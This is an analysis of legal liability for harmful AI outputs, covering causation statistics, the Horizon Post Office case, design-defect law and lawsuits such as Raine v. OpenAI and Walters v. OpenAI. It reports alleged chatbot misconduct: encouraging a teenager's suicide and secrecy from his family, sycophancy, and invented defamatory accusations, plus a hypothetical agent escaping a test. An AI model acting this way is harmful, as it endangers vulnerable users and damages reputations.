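The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised another objection in 1988. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, they showed that the usual attributable fraction generally understates the share of cases to which an exposure contributed, because it misses harms that would have occurred later anyway. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies, and their twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survives. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, although the exposure hastened the exposed person's death.

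This matters in court because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, the law also counts something as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it. Damages may then be smaller. The objection is weak for a chatbot's answer to a single question, which can't arrive early, but stronger for an AI agent that works for weeks. If a flaw makes the agent delete a customer's files on the 3rd of the month instead of the 20th, the monthly count of such incidents doesn't change.

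### Doubling of risk in US courts

American courts developed the doubling test for cases in which people blamed a drug or chemical for an illness. These plaintiffs must prove both general causation, that the substance can cause the illness, and specific causation, that it caused theirs. Studies of groups address only general causation. In a manual for federal judges, Green and colleagues describe courts' use of relative risk for specific causation as an attempt to fit their standard of proof to the available science. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* reports that the epidemiology chapter in the manual's new edition, released in December 2025, keeps much of the old text.

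Two leading cases concerned Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that parents blamed for birth defects. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a federal appeals court's 1995 ruling in *Daubert* that studies had to show the drug more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Havner* in 1997. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, puts the best estimate of Bendectin's relative risk at about 1.1, which gives an attributable fraction of 9%.

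Texas later applied the test to the painkiller Vioxx. A jury had awarded the family of a man named Garza $7 million in actual damages, plus punitive damages. As Justice Hecht recounted, the court of appeals did not read *Havner* as rigidly requiring studies to show a doubling at Garza's dose and duration. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer in 2011. Sanders and colleagues call its decision the most extreme version of the doubling requirement and add that only a few courts treat 2.0 as a strict threshold. In a 2002 case about radiation from the Hanford nuclear site, the court that had decided *Daubert* refused to let a claim fail because the dose was slightly below the one that doubles the risk.

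Sanders and colleagues object that people who apply a strict threshold mistake a lower bound for the probability itself. A strict threshold also gives too much weight to small differences between estimates. A relative risk of 1.9 from well-designed studies can be better evidence than one of 2.1 from weak studies.

Evidence about the individual can also change the result. Green and colleagues describe a disease for which genetics causes half of the background cases. If genetics can be ruled out for a plaintiff, the exposure becomes a more likely cause. Similarly, suppose half of the chatbot's baseline errors come from misspelled drug names, and this user spelled the name correctly. For questions like this one, a rise from 2 to 3 becomes a rise from 1 to 2, and the fraction goes up from 33% to 50%, so any larger rise would pass the test.

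### Rerunning the same input

An investigator can replay the same input many times on both the faulty version of an AI system and one that differs only in the repair, whereas a patient cannot relive the same years without the drug. The resulting error rates apply to this case, so the investigator has much less need to assume that the user was typical.

If the system is deterministic, running each version once is enough to show whether the repair prevents the harmful output. If the output varies at random, the investigator has to estimate each version's rate of harmful output and apply Tian and Pearl's bounds. The table shows four invented results.

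| Harmful outputs in 1,000 runs, faulty version | Harmful outputs in 1,000 runs, repaired version | Lowest PN | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 900 | 400 | 56% | 67% |
| 900 | 880 | 2% | 13% |
| 400 | 380 | 5% | 100% |

The first two results suggest that the flaw caused the harm, and the third shows that the harm would probably have happened without the flaw. The upper bound is useful in the middle two rows because the harmful output is common there. When the rates are a few in 10,000, the upper bound is always 100%.

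The last row is harder to interpret because a second run would often avoid the harm even without the repair. A fresh run of the faulty version would avoid it 60% of the time, and a fresh run of the repaired version would avoid it 62% of the time. The 62% therefore does not show that the flaw was the cause, and the attributable fraction of 5% is a better measure of the flaw's contribution. Investigators can try to hold chance constant by reusing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. This may not work for a language model, because once the two versions choose different words, the rest of their answers can diverge.

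Detecting a rise in the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. Distinguishing 2 from 5 failures per 10,000 requests requires about 61,000 runs of each version, by the sample-size formula used earlier. That may be practical for short chatbot answers, but not for an agent that takes hours to finish a task.

Reruns also depend on what the company has kept. Besides the user's last question, a chatbot's input can include earlier messages, stored memories, hidden instructions and retrieved documents. If the log omits the document that triggered the failure, both versions may perform well and the flaw will look harmless. Nobody can run the comparison if the company has deleted the retired model, and the claimant needs access to any copy it has kept.

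Agents that use tools are also harder to rerun, because web pages and databases change. Investigators can replay the recorded responses, but only while the rerun follows the original path. If the repaired agent searches for something else, the log won't contain a response to that search. Recorded user replies have the same limit, because a user might have replied differently to a better answer.

### The Horizon statistics

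Without such a comparison, people may rely on the general rarity of software errors. The Post Office's expert did this in *Bates v Post Office*, an English case brought by almost 600 sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract. They said Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, had created false shortfalls in their accounts, which their contracts required them to repay. The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime by the sub-postmasters.

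The High Court judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, reproduced the calculation by the expert, Robert Worden:

1. An average of 13,560 branches over 19 years produced about 3 million monthly accounts.
2. The claimants' branches handled only 37% as many transactions as the average branch, so Worden raised the 3 million to about 8 million to reflect their lower risk.
3. A bug that struck 16 times, costing about £1,000 each time, would therefore have had a 2-in-a-million chance of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month.
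4. To bring that chance up to one in ten, Horizon would have needed 50,000 such bugs. The experts had found only a handful, so Worden concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame bugs for their losses.

*Resolving disputes through computer evidence* (Bentham's Gaze, 2019) describes the same argument in terms of money. If the losses from bugs had been spread evenly over all sub-postmasters, the 587 claimants, who were together claiming £18.7 million, would have lost at most £25,000 in total.

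Worden calculated the chance that a bug would affect a random branch, but the court needed to know the chance that a bug had caused a shortfall that had already appeared. Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares the argument to defending someone accused of murder by pointing out that only one person in 100,000 is murdered each year.

The missing number is r₀, the rate of similar shortfalls from other causes. Suppose bugs cause such a shortfall in 2 of every million monthly accounts. If other causes produce 1 per million, bugs account for two thirds of the shortfalls. If other causes produce 1,000 per million, bugs account for about 0.2%, even though they cause just as many shortfalls as before.

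Fraser called the method "wholly flawed" and found that it had "no evidential value". The method assumed that bugs affected branches at random, but one known bug, Dalmellington, appeared to have affected only outreach branches, and another affected only foreign exchange transactions. It also treated the claimants as a random sample, although they had joined the case because they believed that Horizon had caused their losses. Worden objected in cross-examination that joining a lawsuit years later could not have caused bugs. Dawson answers that the claimants could still be an unrepresentative sample. Similarly, a police investigation doesn't cause a murder, but it can identify a suspect who is much more likely to be guilty than a person chosen at random.

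Fraser also found the reasoning circular, because Worden relied on Horizon's "good in-service record" when the trial was about how good that record was. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system for five years before anyone discovered it in 2015. It had affected accounts in that time, although Worden's method would have made this overwhelmingly unlikely.

Fraser said the right approach is to examine what happened in that branch in that period, weigh the evidence for and against a bug, and decide the likely cause of the discrepancy. It does not matter, on this approach, whether millions of other accounts were correct. Fraser preferred the evidence of the claimants' expert, who had worked through the records of reported problems kept by Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon. The judgment concerned what Horizon was capable of and left the individual claims for later.

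Fraser went further and said that statistical analysis did not help to resolve the issues, and that the court would have refused permission for a statistician to give evidence. That was reasonable for Horizon but would be too broad as a general rule, since good rates for comparable cases can be informative. Horizon had no clean baseline, because every branch used the system. Fujitsu also regularly recorded unexplained problems as user error, so shortfalls caused by unrecognised bugs could be counted under other causes. If there are 3 shortfalls per million and 2 are recorded as user error, the attributable fraction is 33%. If an unknown bug really caused one of those 2, the true fraction is 67%. An AI company that attributes unexplained failures to user mistakes or ordinary model error could understate a flaw's contribution in the same way.

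### Paying in proportion

An all-or-nothing rule can give odd results even when the rates are accurate. Instead, under proportional liability, a company pays each injured person a share of the damages equal to the probability that its flaw caused the harm. The table applies both rules to a million chatbot answers, assuming that each dangerous answer causes $10,000 of harm and that courts use the attributable fraction as the probability.

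| Rise per 10,000 answers | Harm due to the flaw | Company pays, all-or-nothing | Company pays, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| From 2 to 5 | $3 million | $5 million | $3 million |

Proportional payments make the company pay for the harm its flaw caused, which gives it a reason to fix even a flaw that raises the error rate by half. But no individual receives the right amount. If the rate rises from 2 to 3, the 100 people harmed by the flaw get a third of their losses, and so do the 200 who would have been harmed anyway. Reruns could reduce this unfairness by providing a separate probability for each person.

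Sanders and colleagues report that most US courts have resisted such schemes. They describe a version in which a plaintiff whose risk rose by 25% recovers 25% of the damages. This would slightly overcharge the company, because the attributable fraction for a 25% rise is 20%.

Proportional liability also makes the award depend directly on the rates. If the court had accepted Worden's assumptions and divided the resulting losses among the Horizon claimants, each would have received at most about £43.

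## When a harmful output counts as a design defect

Someone who sues a product's maker has to prove both that a flaw caused the harm and that the flaw makes the product legally defective. US courts draw many of their definitions from the Restatements of Torts, which the American Law Institute publishes as non-binding summaries of the law. Section 2 of the Institute's 1998 Restatement on products divides defects into the categories in the table. The examples in the table are invented.

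| Category | Definition | Missed tumour | Chatbot that encourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | A damaged chip in one clinic's device corrupts the photograph | One server runs a corrupted copy of the model |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | The model rarely detects pale melanomas, and more training photographs would have helped | The maker's instructions keep the chatbot talking when it should direct the user to help |
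| Inadequate warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The maker does not tell clinics about the weakness with pale melanomas | The maker does not tell parents that safeguards weaken in long conversations |

A warning could help the clinic, which might then send patients with pale moles to a dermatologist. It would help a teenager in a crisis much less, although it might lead a parent to step in.

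### How courts judge a design

The 1965 Restatement treated a product as defective if ordinary consumers would consider it unreasonably dangerous. As Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, most cases at that time concerned manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Courts held makers liable for these defects no matter how careful they had been, because makers could test their products and spread the losses through prices or insurance, while victims could rarely prove what had gone wrong in the factory. These reasons were weaker in disputes about a product's design, and most courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits.

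Some states still apply the older consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The test works best when people know what to expect. Parents know what a homework helper should never tell a child, but few patients know how often to expect a classifier to miss a pale melanoma. California reserves the test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

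The risk-utility test compares costs and benefits across everyone who uses the product. Let H be the expected harm from the product as sold and H′ the expected harm from a safer alternative, including any new harms it causes. Let C be the alternative's added cost and U the usefulness it gives up. On a strict cost-benefit reading, leaving out the alternative makes the product defective if

H − H′ > C + U

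Juries do not literally calculate this, but the two sides argue about its terms. The 1998 Restatement requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that reduces the risk and keeps the product's benefits. Sharkey calls this version especially demanding and notes that few courts have adopted it. Even where the law does not require an alternative, plaintiffs find it hard to persuade a jury that a risk was excessive without showing how the maker could have avoided it.

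The burden of proof can decide a case when nobody has good figures on a design's risks and benefits. The plaintiff usually bears that burden. In California, however, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The manufacturing-defect argument

Plaintiffs would gain a lot if a bad output counted as a manufacturing defect, because they would not need to propose a better design. For the missed tumour, the argument would run as follows:

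1. The maker intended the classifier to identify malignant moles.
2. The classifier called a malignant mole harmless.
3. The product therefore departed from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took every precaution.

The usual objection is that every copy of the model is identical. If a classifier missed a tumour in one clinic, the same classifier in the next clinic would have missed it too, whereas a cracked bottle differs from the others on the shelf. Sharkey similarly observes that ChatGPT's source code is the same on every computer.

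A defect found in every copy of a product can still be a manufacturing defect. If a factory uses the wrong steel in every ladder, all the ladders have a manufacturing defect because the drawings specify a different steel. This argument requires a design that exists separately from the product, and ordinary code may have one. If the design document says that resized photographs must keep their edges and the program cuts them off, the patient can point to a departure from the design, although a court might still call a mistake in every copy a design defect.

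A trained model has no design document that specifies what it should output for a particular photograph. The instruction "detect melanomas" only describes the model's purpose. Falling short of that purpose is not enough to establish a manufacturing defect, just as a car can skid without having one.

Published rules for a chatbot's behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are closer to a blueprint. If the rules forbid encouraging self-harm and the chatbot does it anyway, a plaintiff could argue that it departed from its intended design. But under that argument, a company with strict public rules would face more liability than one with vague rules or none, which would discourage companies from writing good ones.

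If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand times, that answer still results from its design, because the company chose to generate answers partly at random and every copy has the same chance of giving the dangerous one. A cracked bottle is different because the flaw is in that one bottle and not in the others made to the same design.

The argument for a manufacturing defect is strong when one installation differs from the others, as with the misconfigured servers that made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If such an output had injured someone, the plaintiff could have replayed the input on that server and on a correctly configured one. A harmful output that appeared often only on the suspect server would point to a manufacturing defect. If both servers produced it equally often, the plaintiff would have to argue that the design was defective.

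### Alternatives for the missed tumour

Suppose 1,000 patients use the skin-cancer classifier and 50 of them have melanoma. The system misses 10 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, so it classifies 94% of patients correctly. Suppose also that dermatologists judge every referred case correctly and charge $200 for an appointment. The table compares five alternatives with the product as sold. All the figures are invented.

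| Alternative | Net reduction in missed cancers | Added cost | Cost per miss avoided | New errors and burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with more pale melanomas | 3 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 5 more false alarms; 2 cancers that the old model would have caught |
| Add a filter that rejects blurred photographs | 1 | $300 | $300 | 30 patients have to send another photograph |
| Abstain in the 100 least certain cases | 5 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 100 appointments, mostly for harmless moles |
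| Exclude pale moles from the system's use | 4 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 40 patients need another examination and may not get one |
| Have a doctor check every photograph | 8 | $40,000 | $5,000 | The doctor may come to trust the system and overlook its misses |

If the maker spends $2 million on retraining and spreads it over a million patients, the cost is $2,000 per 1,000 patients. The five extra false alarms add $1,000 in appointments.

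Every alternative seems inexpensive compared with a year's delay in treating melanoma, but the average cost per miss avoided doesn't show the cost of each further step. If the maker already refers uncertain cases, having a doctor check every photograph instead would avoid three more misses and cost another $20,000, or about $6,700 per miss avoided. A court that found referring uncertain cases reasonable would not have to find checking every photograph reasonable too.

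Requiring a doctor's check may also remove the reason for buying the product. If the maker sells to rural clinics that have no dermatologist, a system that needs one is a different product, and some patients might get no examination at all. The maker could fairly count that loss under U. Excluding pale moles is also difficult because the clinic decides which moles to photograph. The limit is part of the design if the maker can enforce it in software; otherwise, the patient's complaint is about the instructions.

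The rates in the table are the right evidence on whether the design is defective, but the patient must also show that a better design would have changed this diagnosis. In the example, the retrained model catches 5 of the 10 cancers that the old model missed, but misses 2 that the old model caught. Without further evidence, the chance that retraining would have helped this patient is 50%, and the usual civil standard requires more than 50%. Running the patient's photograph through the retrained model would provide much better evidence.

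That test can't prove a defect by itself, because an expert who retrains the model enough times could probably produce a version that catches this tumour, even if that version misses more cancers overall. The two patients whose cancers only the old model would have caught have no good claim that the retrained model is defective, because it is safer for patients as a group.

### Alternatives for the chatbot

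Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

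The parents plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They do not plead a manufacturing defect, which would mean that the product departed from its intended design. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and say that ChatGPT was working exactly as OpenAI had designed it.

The parents allege that OpenAI at first had ChatGPT refuse outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing the model GPT-4o, the company instead told ChatGPT to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The parents say their son's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

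The complaint dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in its opening pages but to February 2025 in its design-defect claim. The date matters for causation because Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. If the rule had already ended by then, its removal cannot explain why his use rose so steeply the following spring, though the lack of a rule could still have contributed to his death.

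The parents argue that the chatbot's design was defective under both tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they say nobody would expect a chatbot to befriend a minor and then give him instructions for suicide. Under the risk-benefit test, they say safer designs were feasible and obvious. The five kinds of alternative design in the melanoma example have counterparts in this case.

The parents also criticise the model's tendency to agree with users, which retraining could reduce. Retraining might help in conversations that no filter flags as dangerous, but it changes answers on every subject, and its effect on rare crises is hard to measure. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot have caused it, and a claim based on sycophancy has to rest on the earlier version.

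Restoring the refusal rule would be a form of abstention. The parents point out that ChatGPT still refused some requests that raised copyright concerns, which is good evidence that OpenAI could build hard refusals. The drawbacks of refusing are harder to judge. Some people who mention suicide want to talk about a friend or a book, and a person in distress may feel rejected when the conversation stops. In October 2025, Altman wrote that restrictions introduced for mental-health reasons had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" to many users without such problems. OpenAI can cite that as a loss of usefulness, and the parents can reply that enjoyment matters little compared with a death.

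A filter could end dangerous conversations or send the user to a crisis line. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose it catches 99.8% of conversations with people at risk and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. If 1,000 conversations in a million involve someone at risk, it would flag 998 of them and 1,998 of the others. About two in three interruptions would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if an interruption only adds a helpline number, but less so if it locks the account.

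Repeated signals improve these odds. According to the parents, the software flagged 377 of their son's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Suppose a filter acts only after 20 flags. A user who sends 3,000 harmless messages would get 6 false flags on average, and if the mistakes were independent, only about 5 such users in a million would reach 20. But mistakes cluster. A nursing student writing about suicide, for example, would trigger the filter repeatedly. Even so, a filter that uses a user's history seems a more convincing alternative than one that checks each message separately.

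Narrower use could mean keeping minors out or giving them a more restricted version. Both require the company to estimate users' ages, and wrong estimates will sometimes restrict adults and let teenagers through. Human review could mean alerting trained staff or parents. A person can recognise an emergency that software misclassifies, but review reduces privacy and costs money, and some teenagers might stop confiding in anyone if they knew their parents would hear about it.

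The parents object to rules that applied to every conversation, so a full comparison would need to show how often users come to harm under each design. The 377 flags are strong evidence that OpenAI could have detected this user's distress, but not that ending the conversations would have saved him. Replaying his messages under the old rule could show what ChatGPT would have answered, though it couldn't establish what he would have done next.

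### Findings and allegations in court

Before judging a chatbot's design, a court may have to decide whether the chatbot is a product. Sharkey describes a case in which people fell seriously ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claims because the book's contents were ideas and expression. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. More recently, someone was hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. The system's answer could arguably resemble either the book or the charts.

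*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same problem. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. She blamed Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, alleging that its human-like design led him to read too much meaning into its text. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that Google was liable for supplying a component and for aiding Character Technologies. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

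Lawyers have read the ruling differently. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers the question still open. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it contains no finding that the app was defective or caused the death. The parties settled before the court reached those issues.

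The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to chatbots, because a training choice causes harm through the words the model produces. The distinction favours plaintiffs who criticise a missing safeguard, such as an age check, over those who criticise a particular sentence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

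In its November 2025 answer in the Raine case, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse. It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are allegations too. The earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation, and the referrals bear on how well the safeguards worked. The terms of use are weaker evidence that the design was safe, since a maker can foresee that teenagers will ignore them.

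According to Mondaq, as of January 2026 the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February. Coordination lets one judge manage similar suits but does not decide their merits. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as unresolved.

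OpenAI has raised a different defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This defence works better against a claim that OpenAI should have warned of the attack than against a design claim, where the company need only have been able to foresee this type of harm.

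On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims while ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Montana adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June.

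These suits may do little to clarify what a design defect is. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer-protection laws. A state that alleges deception must show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, which it could do without identifying a better design. A company that described its product's dangers honestly might defeat the deception claim and still be liable for a design defect.

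*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that "no system can be perfect." OpenAI also said it would keep adding safeguards, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The fact that no system is perfect does not rebut a claim that a particular safeguard was affordable and missing. OpenAI's current controls are some evidence that such safeguards are feasible, but a plaintiff would have to show that they were also feasible when the harm occurred.

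### Product liability or negligence

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law should govern such cases. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, favours product liability, using the regulation of medicines as a model. Regulators review a drug before it is sold, but some dangers appear only once many different people take it. Lawsuits then uncover evidence and give the maker a reason to keep testing. Sharkey expects the same for AI, especially while regulators know too little to set good rules in advance. Under product liability, injured people could also focus on the product instead of having to reconstruct what happened inside a secretive company.

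Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, under which a developer is liable for failing to take reasonable care, partly because it covers cases that product liability fits poorly. A company that releases a model's weights for free or uses the model only internally may not have sold anybody a product. But if a laboratory's own agent escaped a test and damaged a stranger's computers, the stranger could still argue that the laboratory had been careless. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

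For design defects, negligence and product liability are more alike than their names would lead one to expect, since Sharkey herself describes the risk-utility test as "negligence-inflected". The difference matters more when the complaint is about a company's procedures. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that would have revealed a dangerous weakness. Skipping the test is evidence of negligence, but under product liability the plaintiff has to show what was wrong with the released model.

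Sharkey and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether liability helps reveal risks. Sharkey expects it to, while Ramakrishnan warns that it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because the results may help a plaintiff. Both effects are plausible, since a company that expects to be sued over known dangers has reason to find and fix those it can repair cheaply but to avoid looking for the rest. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts must check developers' work before release, and Sharkey wants regulation as well as lawsuits.

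Legislators could remove some of the doubt about whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product-liability claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most capable general-purpose models liable as manufacturers, unless the harm resulted from someone else's substantial and unforeseeable alteration of the model.

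Under the model bill, developers could not defend themselves by showing that a model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. An injured person would still have to prove a defect under the existing categories. To decide whether there was a defect, courts would consider whether people could realistically intervene, how the company managed risks and how well it tested the model before release. Following the state of the art would not protect a company that fell short on these points. Because courts would consider testing and risk management, the bill would bring product liability closer to the negligence approach Ramakrishnan prefers.

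The bill would not help the patient with the missed tumour, because it excludes models that a developer designs and deploys for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. A claim about the skin-cancer classifier would still depend on a state's ordinary product law.

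## Known failure rates as a defence

In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the company warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The case was an early test of the defence, open to any AI company, that some outputs will be wrong, that users know this, and that no developer can prevent it.

### The accusation against Walters

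On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation, he gave only the document's web address, and ChatGPT said it had no internet access and could not read it. He entered the address again, and ChatGPT described an invented lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never been the foundation's treasurer.

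Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had the real complaint and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. He soon confirmed that the accusation was false and never published it. The next day, he and Walters re-entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. OpenAI cited this in its defence, although two attempts without the error are weak evidence that it is rare, because they rule out only error rates above about 78% with 95% confidence.

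Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length:

- The output was not defamatory. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, because OpenAI had warned of errors, the model's training data ended before the lawsuit began, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Riehl himself did not believe it.
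- OpenAI was not at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason found that he had not even shown negligence.
- Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages, and any damages that the law presumes would have required actual malice.

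### Liability for every error

Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reports. Cason's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. A publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher in its position would.
2. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would sometimes be wrong, as any publisher knows that it can make mistakes.
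3. If that knowledge were enough for negligence, OpenAI would be liable for every false output, no matter how much care it took.
4. Liability regardless of care is strict liability, so Walters had not made out a case of negligence.

The reasoning is sound but limited, because a known error rate does not prove that a company was either careless or careful. ChatGPT had just correctly replied to Riehl that it could not open the link. A safeguard that kept it to that reply would have prevented the accusation, and Walters could have argued that a reasonable developer would have built one. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief with a similar proposal, that a court could borrow a test from design-defect cases and require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

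Cason also objected that under Walters's rule OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT at all "without facing liability for any mistaken output". That describes strict liability but gives no reason to reject it. Drinks companies are strictly liable for bottles that explode, and they still sell drinks. The better reason is that the First Amendment generally requires fault in defamation cases. It does not require fault in claims over physical injuries from defective products, so this part of the ruling would be of little use to the maker of the skin-cancer classifier.

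### What the result depended on

OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that all the major language models hallucinate, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, and that nobody could feasibly check every answer before the user saw it. Walters offered no opposing expert, so the court heard no evidence that OpenAI could have prevented this kind of error at a reasonable cost. A better-prepared plaintiff could now point to the large differences in how often leading models guess. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the court also compared OpenAI with an industry standard that OpenAI, as the largest company, more or less sets.

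The warnings mattered to the rulings on both meaning and fault. OpenAI's terms of use attributed possible errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). OpenAI also warned users below the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. But Walters had not agreed to any terms for that conversation. Only Riehl saw the warnings, so they protected Walters only to the extent that Riehl heeded them. Because the same notice appears under every answer, readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

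Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. An employer who asked ChatGPT about a job applicant might have believed a similar accusation and rejected the applicant. The applicant would then have evidence of real harm and, as a private person, would not have to prove actual malice to recover for it. Inforrm (2026) expects the harder cases to involve readers who rely on an answer, wider circulation and greater damage. It also suggests that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to say that a reasonable user would not have believed the output.

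The decision does not bind courts elsewhere. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, found no report of an appeal as of mid-November 2026.

### Later rulings on false AI statements

In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a similar claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal conviction. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony, whereas Google had not yet shown which warnings appeared to which users. Delaware law also does not require a reader to have believed the statement.

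Starbuck says he had complained to Google since 2023 and that its legal department received two letters before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he proves this, his case will differ from *Walters* in an important way. A company can know that 2% of its chatbot's answers are false without knowing which ones, but after a complaint it knows about a particular falsehood and can try to stop the chatbot from repeating it. Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He relies on the chatbot's output for the claims that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it, and either claim could be another hallucination. The judge accepted them only as possibilities, which is all Delaware requires at this stage.

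In May 2026, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked both publishers to unrelated companies and said that one was known for dubious business practices. They appeared for searches that combined a company name with the German word for a scam, a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested.

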